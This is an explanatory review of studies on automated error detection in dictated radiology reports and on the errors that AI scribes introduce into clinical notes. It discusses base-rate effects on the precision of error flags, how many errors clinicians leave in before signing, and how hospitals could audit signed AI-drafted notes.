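Later detectors used BERT, a type of language model that considers the words on both sides of a gap. Developers train it by hiding words in a text and having it predict them. Chaudhari, Liu and Chen (2022), in *Application of a Domain-specific BERT for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, describe a detector built in three steps:

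1. They took a BERT model that others had trained on biomedical and clinical text, and trained it further on the concluding impressions of 114,008 reports from two San Francisco hospitals.
2. A program planted errors in those impressions by adding words, deleting them or replacing them, using a code for how words sound.
3. The model learned to label each word as normal, wrongly added or wrongly substituted, or as the first word after a deletion.

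The program gave each word a 7.4% chance of becoming an error, which was the error rate of the drafts in the 2018 audit. According to the paper, 34.7% of the program's errors were insertions and 27.0% were deletions. The 2018 audit had those two figures the other way round, so the team seems to have swapped them, either in the program or only in the paper. If the program used the swapped figures, the model trained on fewer deletions than it should have. Deletions made up 19 of the 34 errors the team later found in signed reports.

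The detector did worse on real errors than on planted ones. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct word was 0.97 for planted errors and 0.88 for real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The real errors came from 92 sentences that four radiologists collected while dictating. For deletions alone, the chance fell from 0.94 to 0.61, although the 0.61 is a very imprecise estimate.

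Chaudhari and colleagues also trained a second model to suggest corrections for planted errors. Its first suggestion was right for 45.6% of the errors, and its top three suggestions included the right word for 55.9%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

For a test on signed reports, a medical trainee read 2,000 sentences from impressions and marked the errors. After the team excluded sentences that software had split wrongly, 34 had an error and 1,728 did not. The detector flagged 28 of the 34, a sensitivity of 82%. It correctly passed 1,521 of the error-free sentences, or 88%, but raised false alarms on the other 207. The share of flags that were right was therefore

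28 ÷ (28 + 207) ≈ 12%

or about one in eight. (The paper's analysis of mistakes gives a different count, with 128 false alarms and ten missed errors. On those figures, about one flag in six would be right.)

The detector was right about most sentences, but error-free sentences outnumbered the others by about 50 to one. Even a modest false-alarm rate therefore produced far more false alarms than there were errors to find. If *p* is the share of sentences with an error, *s* the share of those that the detector flags and *f* the share of error-free sentences that it flags, then the precision of the detector (the share of its flags that are right) is given by

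precision = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In the signed reports, 1.9% of sentences contained an error (*p*). The detector flagged 82% of those sentences (*s*) and 12% of the sentences without errors (*f*), so about 12% of its flags were right. If half of the sentences had contained an error, as in many tests with planted errors, 87% of its flags would have been right. To make half of its flags right on the signed reports, the team would have had to cut the false-alarm rate from 12% to about 1.6% without missing more errors.

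The impressions averaged about 3.5 sentences. At that length, the detector would raise about 41 false alarms for every 100 reports, find five or six errors and miss one. With that many false alarms, radiologists might soon start dismissing flags without reading them.

A detector with 12% precision can still be useful. A proofreader who read only the flagged sentences would find 82% of the errors by reading 13% of the text. Such a detector might suit a department with a separate proofreader better than one where radiologists must deal with every flag before signing.

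### Language models on planted errors

More recent studies have mostly used general-purpose language models. Researchers give the model a report and a prompt that lists the kinds of error to look for. The model returns the passages that seem wrong, often with a reason and a correction.

GPT-4 was the main model in the early tests. In a 2024 test, it found 82.7% of planted errors, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. But when it checked 10,000 real reports, only 6% of its flags were correct, according to Kim and colleagues.

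*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025) tested models from June 2024 on 100 reports with 397 planted errors. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors and GPT-4 found 83%. Llama 3 and Mixtral, which a hospital could run on its own computers, found 79% and 73%. The four models together raised one false alarm on 20 error-free reports, but 20 reports are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A model that raises a false alarm on one report in ten would still have about a 12% chance of raising none on 20.

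How many errors a language model finds can depend heavily on the prompt. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 64 errors planted in emergency reports from Guangzhou. The model found 61% of them with instructions alone and 84% when the prompt included six example reports. Four senior radiologists each found 72% to 94% of the errors, and four residents each found 36% to 53%.

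Warr, Anthony and colleagues at Oxford asked language models whether the conclusion of a cancer scan report agreed with its findings (*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, 2026). Listing "false" before "true" in the prompt raised the false-alarm rate of Google's Gemma 3 from 16% to 71%.

Warr and colleagues also trained small BERT models on the hospital's own reports, with planted errors such as "left" for "right" or "mild" for "severe". A model with 15 million parameters had a balanced accuracy (the average of its scores on reports with and without errors) of 94.4%. The best general model scored 84.0% with prompting alone. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, matched the small model's 94.4% after training on the same task. A hospital may therefore not need a very large model for this kind of check.

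However, the models may partly have learned to recognise the words the researchers swapped. When Warr and colleagues left certain pairs, such as "mild" and "severe", out of the planted errors used in training, the models detected 1.5 to 26 percentage points fewer of the errors involving those words. Real speech recognition errors are far more varied than a list of word pairs, so a detector's score on planted errors may be weak evidence of how well it would find real ones.

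### Language models on real reports

Several recent studies have tested language models on reports without planted errors. Sun, Teichman and colleagues in New York searched 55,339 chest X-ray reports and kept only the errors that two models agreed on (*Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, 2025). The table compares their results with those of four other studies.

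| Study and checker | Text checked | Share with an error | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhari and colleagues, BERT | 1,762 sentences from signed reports | 1.9% | 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, o3 in a three-pass method | 1,000 reports | At least 1.4% | 16% |
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama 3 in agreement | 55,339 reports | Unknown | 50% to 82% |
| Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 800 emergency reports | About 15% or more | 57% |
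| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 | 95,582 reports | 4.6% | 90% |

Kim and colleagues set out to reduce false alarms. When they gave OpenAI's o3 model whole reports with a single prompt, they had to review 192 of the 1,000 reports, and 6.3% of the flags were correct. In the three-pass method, a small, cheap model first extracted only the findings and impression. o3 then listed possible errors, and finally rechecked each one, with instructions to keep only those that every trained radiologist would agree were errors.

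The three-pass method cut the number of reports needing human review from 192 to 88 per 1,000 and raised the share of correct flags to 15.9%. It found 14 confirmed errors, compared with 12 for the single prompt. At $3 per human review, the total cost per confirmed error fell from about $49 to $19. The share of correct flags dropped to 8.1% when the team used the smaller o4-mini model instead of o3.

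Some of the flags that disappeared had marked real dictation or typing errors. One report had "chest removal" where another passage had "chest tube removal". The single prompt flagged this, but the team counted it as a false alarm because the missing word did not create a clinical contradiction. They did the same with all typographical errors and with possible errors they could not confirm from the images. The true precision was therefore probably higher than 15.9%, but the method would miss some errors that a dictation audit would count.

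Sun and colleagues reduced false alarms by flagging a report only when GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3 trained on planted errors both found the same type of error in it. They flagged 606 reports, about 1.1% of the total. Two radiologists checked 200 of these, 50 for each of four error types. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and only one did in another 64, which is why the table gives a range from 50% to 82%. Nobody checked the reports that weren't flagged, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

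Shen and colleagues reported higher precision partly because errors were more common in their reports. According to their methods section, nobody had yet verified the 800 reports. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged 117 as having errors and wrongly flagged 90, about 13% of the remaining reports. If it had the same false-alarm rate on signed reports, and 2% of those had an error, at most about 13% of its flags would be correct, close to the figure for BERT. However, the researchers judged 17 of the 90 false alarms useful, mostly because they pointed to ways to make the report clearer or more complete.

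The 2026 study from Kunming by Wang and colleagues is the strongest evidence that a language model can overcome the base-rate problem. Alibaba's Qwen3 model flagged 99% of the reports in which two senior radiologists had confirmed an error. Its precision was 90%, which implies about 490 false alarms among 91,151 error-free reports, or roughly one in 190. At a second hospital, with 44,839 reports, its balanced accuracy was 94%. In the smaller test of 335 errors, Qwen3 found and correctly categorised 96%, compared with 45% to 67% for radiologists. It took about six seconds per report, while the radiologists took roughly a minute.

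Better software explains only part of the gap between Qwen3's 90% and the 16% that Kim and colleagues achieved. Wang and colleagues counted typing mistakes, wrong numbering and findings missing from the conclusion as errors, so some flags that were right in Kunming would have been false alarms in the other study. Qwen3's accuracy also rose, without explanation, from 96% in the 10,000-report trial that led the team to choose it to 99% on the full set. A program that never flagged anything would have been right about 95.4% of the full set.

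Zhou, Wei and colleagues also used 1,551 real errors from reports that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had later changed. In the main test, DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors and GPT-4 found 65%. In a smaller test that included 100 error-free reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3% of the error-free reports. Junior radiologists found 80% of the errors and senior radiologists found 78%. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on wrongly added words, finding ten of 19, while the best radiologists found 17.

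The Wenzhou errors occurred naturally, but they were probably easier to find than typical retained errors because somebody had already noticed and corrected them. The team also used models such as DeepSeek-R1 to suggest possible errors when preparing the answer key. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but the process could still have favoured DeepSeek-R1.

The Oxford study includes a very small test on errors that radiologists had certainly signed. In seven test reports, a clinician had later added a note correcting an error. Four were left-right errors, two were typing errors and one was a missing negation. The best small BERT model caught all four left-right errors, while Llama 3 caught three of them and one typing error. Neither caught the missing negation.

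All these studies tested whether a checker could find errors, but none tested whether it reduced the number left after signing. A flagged error is fixed only if the radiologist reads the flag, believes it and makes the right correction. A hospital could measure the effect on signed reports by switching the checker on for a random half of its reports and comparing the signed reports in both halves with the recordings.

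### What a text-only checker cannot find

A checker that has only the text cannot reliably detect an error that leaves the report plausible and consistent, such as a missing "as needed" after a dose of oxycodone. A better language model cannot solve this, because the necessary information is not in the document.

The San Francisco radiologists collected 92 sentences with errors while dictating, and ten of these sentences were grammatically and medically correct. The detector saw only single sentences, so the rest of the report might have exposed some of those errors. But the share of undetectable errors is probably higher in signed reports than in drafts, because radiologists correct many of the obvious ones before signing.

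The high detection rates in recent studies exclude errors that cannot be detected from the report text alone. In the Kunming study, the senior radiologists prepared the answer key using only the text, so Qwen3's 99% detection rate covers only errors visible there. The Wenzhou team excluded reports if checking the error required looking at the images again.

Software that checks the report against the recording could find some of the missing words. In *Virtual Transcriptionist Dictation Assistant*, the American College of Radiology proposes software that would take both the radiologist's voice recording and the report text. It could compare the two, as a transcriptionist would, and flag a "no" that the radiologist said but the speech recognition software dropped.

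A checker would not catch a radiologist's own slip, such as saying "left" for "right", by listening to the recording. The checker would need the doctor's order or the image to find it.

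## Whether the findings carry over to AI-written drafts

An AI scribe records a consultation, drafts the clinical note with a language model and passes the draft to the clinician to edit and sign. Other systems draft discharge summaries from the notes in a patient's record. As with dictation, hospitals rely on the person who signs to catch the mistakes. According to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), regulators in Great Britain also rely on this check, and do not class a scribe that summarises a consultation as a medical device, on the grounds that a clinician reviews the summary.

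The dictation audits give a reason to doubt that this review will work well:

1. Clinicians who sign machine-written drafts leave some of the errors in.
2. They most easily miss errors that read well.
3. Language models write text that reads well.
4. Signing will therefore filter AI drafts no better than it filtered dictation.

O'Kane and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the 2018 audit, but transcriptionists made most of the improvement they cite, and an AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the clinician. Front-end dictation is a closer comparison because clinicians correct the text themselves. In the Boston experiment, physicians correcting alone left 41% of the software's errors in place.

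### Errors that clinicians leave in AI drafts

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI drafts, from a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomised 153 children to two groups. Staff assembled the discharge documents for one group from standard templates, and a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted them for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

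Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Twenty of these 44 errors (45%) remained in the signed documents. That is close to the 41% in the Boston experiment, although the trial was small and the 45% covers only two kinds of error.

The errors clinicians leave in may not matter much. None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. But 58 AI-drafted documents are too few to rule out an occasional serious error. If 5% of such documents contained one, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of finding none in a sample of 58.

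Editing records measure how much clinicians change, but not which errors they miss. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. In these, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

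Physicians may have read the notes they left unedited. In a separate sample of 356 drafts, the physicians had no concerns about 68%, so all 143 unedited notes could have been correct. The differences between physicians are a better clue to how closely they checked. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat clinics, but some physicians probably also checked more closely than others.

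When clinicians edit AI drafts, they change clinical content as well as style. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in California. They grouped the 1,804 changes into 713 edited passages, of which 40.0% involved orders for tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medications. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", meaning 500 mg twice a day. The researchers sampled only edited notes and did not look for errors that remained.

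*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also reports that some clinicians use AI drafts only for the sections they trust. Clinicians whose notes involve complex reasoning or face close scrutiny from insurers and lawyers reported more work correcting errors and restoring missing details. A hospital's average could therefore hide large differences in how carefully its clinics review drafts.

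### Remembering a conversation instead of a sentence

A clinician who dictates a note composes every sentence in it. If the software drops "as needed", the clinician may remember saying it. An AI scribe selects material from a conversation and rewords it, so the clinician first sees the sentences in the draft and can compare them only with a memory of the visit.

Clinicians may also remember less of a consultation when an AI scribe takes the notes. The Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences* summarises a review by researchers in Edinburgh, who point out that taking notes by hand helps clinicians reason about what the patient has said. They warn that leaving this work to a scribe can reduce recall. A clinician who remembers less will find it harder to notice what is missing from the note.

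Being new to the text could help clinicians in other ways, as it helped students in some of the proofreading experiments. It probably helps more with noticing odd or contradictory wording than with noticing omissions.

Whether clinicians catch an error depends on what they know about the case as well as how the sentence reads. In the discharge trial, they removed 82% of the model's unsupported additions but corrected 27% of its wrongly expanded abbreviations, although both were presumably equally fluent. They had just treated the child, so they could recognise a symptom or instruction that nobody had mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the record. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

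Clinicians can notice omissions too, at least when asked to look for them. Physicians in the Davis pilot recorded on a short form whether the draft had left out anything they would have included, and they reported omissions in 18% of drafts. They usually completed the form on the day of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours afterwards. Physicians signing an ordinary note get no such prompt. The 18% also excludes omissions that the pilot's physicians didn't notice, because they checked the drafts only against their own memory.

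### What errors look like in an AI-written note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes two stages at which an AI scribe can go wrong. Speech recognition software first transcribes the conversation and works out who is speaking. A language model then selects, condenses and arranges the material as a note. If the software assigns a sentence to the wrong speaker, the note can misreport a doctor's question as a symptom the patient described, or a relative's illness as the patient's own, in a sentence that reads naturally.

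AI scribes still make the recognition errors familiar from dictation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports several cases that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England collected. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe omitted "null", which gave the patient a diagnosis that the test had ruled out. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

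These cases resemble the lost negations and confused drug names in dictated notes, but their cause is harder to establish. The speech recogniser may have missed "null", or the language model may have dropped it after it was transcribed correctly.

In Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), several patients describe finding errors that a health professional had missed. One was a wrong diagnosis, which the patient recognised because they worked in healthcare. The 44 stories Healthwatch received came from people who chose to respond, so they show that errors get past clinicians but not how often.

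Some mistakes are easy to see. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where the scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", or plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". A cardiologist would probably notice both, which is the best reason to doubt that AI errors always read well. But the second error is grammatical, and it might pass as a symptom in a psychiatric note.

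Fox and colleagues give a wider range of examples. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the notes with transcripts. The table lists some of the errors and the information a clinician would need to catch them.

| What happened in the consultation | What the scribe wrote | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | The advice, but no diagnosis | Memory of the conversation |
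| The doctor could not examine a patient by telephone | A physical examination describing the rash | Knowing it was a telephone call |
| Staff still had to arrange an ECG, a heart tracing | The ECG took place that day | Memory of the plan, or the test records |
| The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace | The thumb splint was applied | Memory, or sometimes the plan in the same note |
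| The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | An allergy to aspirin | Asking the patient or checking the record |
| The dose was up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | Memory, the recording or the prescription |

A dictation system that only misses or mishears words could also have lost the diagnosis or halved the dose, but it would not make errors closely resembling the others. In those, the scribe filled a gap, misread a plan or recorded something the doctor had taken back. The invented allergy could have been dangerous because the patient had chest pain and might have needed aspirin.

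A signing clinician should be able to catch several of them. For example, a clinician who remembers that the consultation was by telephone can reject the examination without replaying the recording. But the clinician has to stop and compare the sentence with the consultation, and may not think to do so when the wording is fluent. Fox and colleagues suspect that fluent errors often survive review, but they did not test this, because no clinician edited or signed the notes.

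### How many errors the drafts contain

In the Davis pilot, the physicians who had seen the patients rated the drafts. Besides the omissions, they found invented information in 11.5% of the 356 drafts. In 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. One note attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

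Physicians rated invented statements as serious more often than omissions, giving one of the two highest severity ratings to 9 of the 41 invented statements and 7 of the 64 omissions. These numbers are small, and the physicians may have found it easier to imagine harm from a false statement than from a missing one. They were also volunteers and early adopters who rated only 4.7% of their notes.

Fox and colleagues used AI models to search 565 notes, which produced 5,898 possible errors of at least medium importance. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3% of the total). The AI scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still had an error.

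The result depended heavily on the reviewing model's instructions. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and had one of the models review the same candidate errors under a looser standard, keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Neither figure is the true error rate, since the stricter standard excludes arguable problems and the looser one includes matters of style and filing.

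Clinicians' judgments seemed closer to the looser standard, which gave the higher error count. Two clinicians judged a small sample of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. They accepted 32 of the 33 that the models had confirmed and all 13 that the models had rejected. The strict count may therefore leave out many errors that clinicians would want to correct, or the two clinicians may have tended to accept any problem they were shown.

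Differences in standards also explain much of the disagreement about omissions. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare, but only 23% of the errors in their own. The reviewing models confirmed a quarter of the suspected inventions and 6% of the suspected omissions. A model can check a suspected invention by searching the transcript, but to confirm an omission it must decide what belonged in the note. The share of notes with omissions was similar in this test (15.4%) and the Davis pilot (18%).

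Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared notes that 11 AI tools and 18 people wrote from the same audio of five standard primary care cases from the Veterans Health Administration (reported by HealthDay, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI tool had written each one. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3. AI notes did particularly badly on thoroughness.

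This is good evidence that people wrote better notes than these tools did unaided, but the scores cover organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy. The rating scale is also not very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two ratings of the same emergency notes barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is a perfect match). The result is more convincing because it was consistent across five cases and 30 raters, but it still concerns drafts that no clinician had corrected.

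Other studies of drafts found similar kinds of error at very different rates. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports omissions in 47% of the summaries that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote of 100 emergency visits, and invented content in 42%, although the average potential for harm was low. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products tested left something out, but every product's notes were rated good or excellent.

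Reports from users show that these errors also occur in practice. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) draws on 428 comments from 279 physicians. Some said the notes needed little editing, while others described notes with wrong immunisations, invented examination findings and missing symptoms. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in which two scribes improved some measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. According to Fox and colleagues, the trial collected reports of errors by survey, so these reports, like the physicians' comments, cover only errors that somebody noticed.

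### The case that signed AI notes contain fewer errors

Even if clinicians filter AI drafts no better than dictated ones, the signed notes could still be more accurate, because the number of retained errors also depends on how many were in the draft:

retained errors = errors in the draft × survival fraction + errors introduced while editing

(Here the survival fraction covers only errors that were already in the draft.)

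The 618 confirmed findings in the test of three scribes include repeats, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 to 530 distinct errors, depending on how the findings are grouped. About three-quarters of the findings were critical, meaning that they could plausibly change clinical action or safety, so each draft had perhaps 0.4 to 0.7 critical errors on average. As a rough comparison, the speech recogniser's drafts in the 2018 audit averaged 2.2 clinically significant errors, and the transcriptionists' versions averaged 0.2.

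If clinicians removed half of the critical errors in AI drafts, roughly the share that physicians removed in the 2018 audit, each signed note would still have 0.2 to 0.4 critical errors on average. The signed notes in the 2018 audit had 0.1, and the emergency notes that physicians apparently corrected without a transcriptionist had 0.2. On these figures, an AI scribe would do worse than dictation with a transcriptionist, and about as well as front-end dictation, or somewhat worse. But the studies define critical errors differently, and a looser standard for counting them would have raised the AI count several times. The emergency audit probably missed some errors too.

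Instead of dictating or using AI drafts, many clinicians type their notes, often from memory, and leave things out. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* cites estimates that notes written by people contain an average of at least one error and four omissions. Fox and colleagues report that doctors in that study checked 12,999 sentences written by a language model and found invented content in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if such sentences occurred at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

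A comparison by a scribe vendor, which Fox and colleagues also cite, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The physicians did better, but the 20% suggests that their notes are a less reliable standard than one might assume. The raters answered a single yes-or-no question, so some of the 20% may reflect how strict that question was.

Two experiments compared edited AI drafts with documents that clinicians wrote themselves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 doctors at an eye department in Kyoto wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six fictional patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine worked from templates without AI. Specialists then rated the documents from 0 to 10 without knowing how each was produced.

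| Document | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited | Doctor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

The unedited drafts scored lowest. The edited drafts scored higher than what doctors wrote on their own, and the difference was statistically significant for referral letters but not for discharge summaries. Takayama and colleagues suggest that a draft spares doctors from having to find and arrange information, which leaves them freer to judge the content.

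The doctors knew they were in a study, and one specialist rated all the documents for each case, so the scores may not be reproducible. The scores also measure overall quality, not the number of errors. On the other hand, the drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google has long since surpassed, and a stronger model would presumably give doctors better drafts.

Song, Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison at a Korean hospital (*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*). Six emergency physicians wrote notes on 50 cases with and without AI drafts. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the AI-assisted notes scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and 4.23 for completeness, compared with 4.20 and 4.03 for manual notes. But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the physicians' editing seems to have removed some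 useful information.

These two experiments are the best reason to think that AI drafts can improve signed documents. However, both involved summaries of written records, which are easier to check than summaries of conversations because the doctor can reopen the record. A doctor using an AI scribe must rely on memory or replay the consultation. The results therefore support AI-drafted discharge documents more strongly than AI-drafted consultation notes.

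Clinicians may also check less carefully as the drafts improve. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop run by the British medicines regulator raised this concern. If a new model halves the errors in drafts but clinicians leave twice the share uncorrected, signed notes will contain as many errors as before. Clinics that adopt a scribe to see more patients may also not allow clinicians the time that editing takes, which averaged 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite.

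The evidence so far shows that clinicians leave errors in AI drafts and catch some kinds far better than others. It does not establish the argument's last step, that signed AI notes contain more errors than the notes they replace. Whether they do depends on the quality of the draft and on whether the alternative is a transcriptionist, a clinician correcting dictation alone, or a clinician typing.

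### What happens to an error after signing

Once a clinician signs a note, other people and programs use it as a source. According to Sorin and Klang (2026) in *AI Scribe Safety*, its contents can end up in referrals, orders, billing codes, disease registries and summaries by other AI tools. A wrong dose may reappear in the next medication list. If the AI scribe leaves out breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it.

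Copying was common long before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. Copying can also make an error look more trustworthy, as when the wrong insulin dose in the Alabama case reached a signed order. The same could happen with an invented allergy, because after three clinicians have copied it, the record seems to contain three sources for it.

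Sorin and Klang argue this in a letter and do not measure how often it happens. Some errors will stop spreading when a pharmacist queries a dose or a patient reads the note. In the Healthwatch stories, patients sometimes got the record changed, but they could correct only what they saw and understood. An omission is harder to catch later, because readers can take a symptom's absence from the note as evidence that the patient did not have it.

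### How to audit signed AI notes

A hospital could measure retained errors in AI-written notes by adapting the method of the 2018 dictation audit. It would need to keep the audio, the scribe's transcript, the first draft, any edited versions and the signed note. The audio would let auditors tell corrections from new information, which was impossible in the Seattle study. The hospital could also log how long each draft was open before the clinician signed it.

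The auditors could have two clinicians listen to the recording and, before seeing any draft, separately list the facts that the note should contain. The clinicians would then agree on a final list and mark the essential facts. The auditors would compare the note with this list rather than with a word-for-word transcript, because a good note leaves out most of the conversation. Fox and colleagues say that the creators of one set of test consultations proposed such checklists in 2022 because expert evaluators disagreed so much about AI-written notes.

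The auditors would also have to decide in advance whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. Fox and colleagues examined 40 suspected omissions that their reviewing models had rejected, and in ten of them the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

The auditors could find recognition errors by comparing the audio with the scribe's transcript, and find what the language model had omitted or invented by comparing the transcript with the draft. In a case like "null demyelination", they could see which part of the system had lost the word.

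Auditors should follow each error from the draft to the signed note, because totals like those in the 2018 audit show only the net reduction in errors. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), the instructions for an AI tool that classifies clinicians' edits to discharge summaries include a warning that an edit may introduce an error or add unsupported information. Auditors would need to check such additions against the patient's record, because they may not have come up in the conversation.

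If a nurse, transcriptionist or program checks the draft before the clinician does, the audit should measure what each removes. People would still have to search for omissions. According to Fox and colleagues, the companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) shows that AI reviewers with ordinary instructions detect missing content little better than chance.

Other clinicians should then judge which errors are significant, without knowing whether each came from a draft or a signed note, or whether a person or an AI scribe wrote it. The auditors should mix in some correct statements so that they can tell a judge who recognises errors from one who accepts every suggested error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own checks. Several judges should assess each item, because clinicians often disagree. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians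 judged whether documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Auditors would need a different standard for radiology reports that software drafts from images, since there is no conversation to replay. Radiologists could read the images without seeing the draft and agree on the findings. The auditors could then compare the draft and the signed report with those findings to see whether the signing radiologist had corrected the software's errors or left them in.

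To find out whether AI reduces errors overall, the hospital would also need notes written without AI. It could randomly assign consultations to an AI scribe, front-end dictation or typing, and audit all three the same way. In the 2018 audit, 7.8% of signed notes had a clinically significant error. Distinguishing that rate from one twice as high would take about 270 notes per group, and more if each clinician contributed several. Studies of this size are practical. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes one with 1,294 real hospital stays, half of which received an AI-drafted summary for a clinician to review before sign-off.
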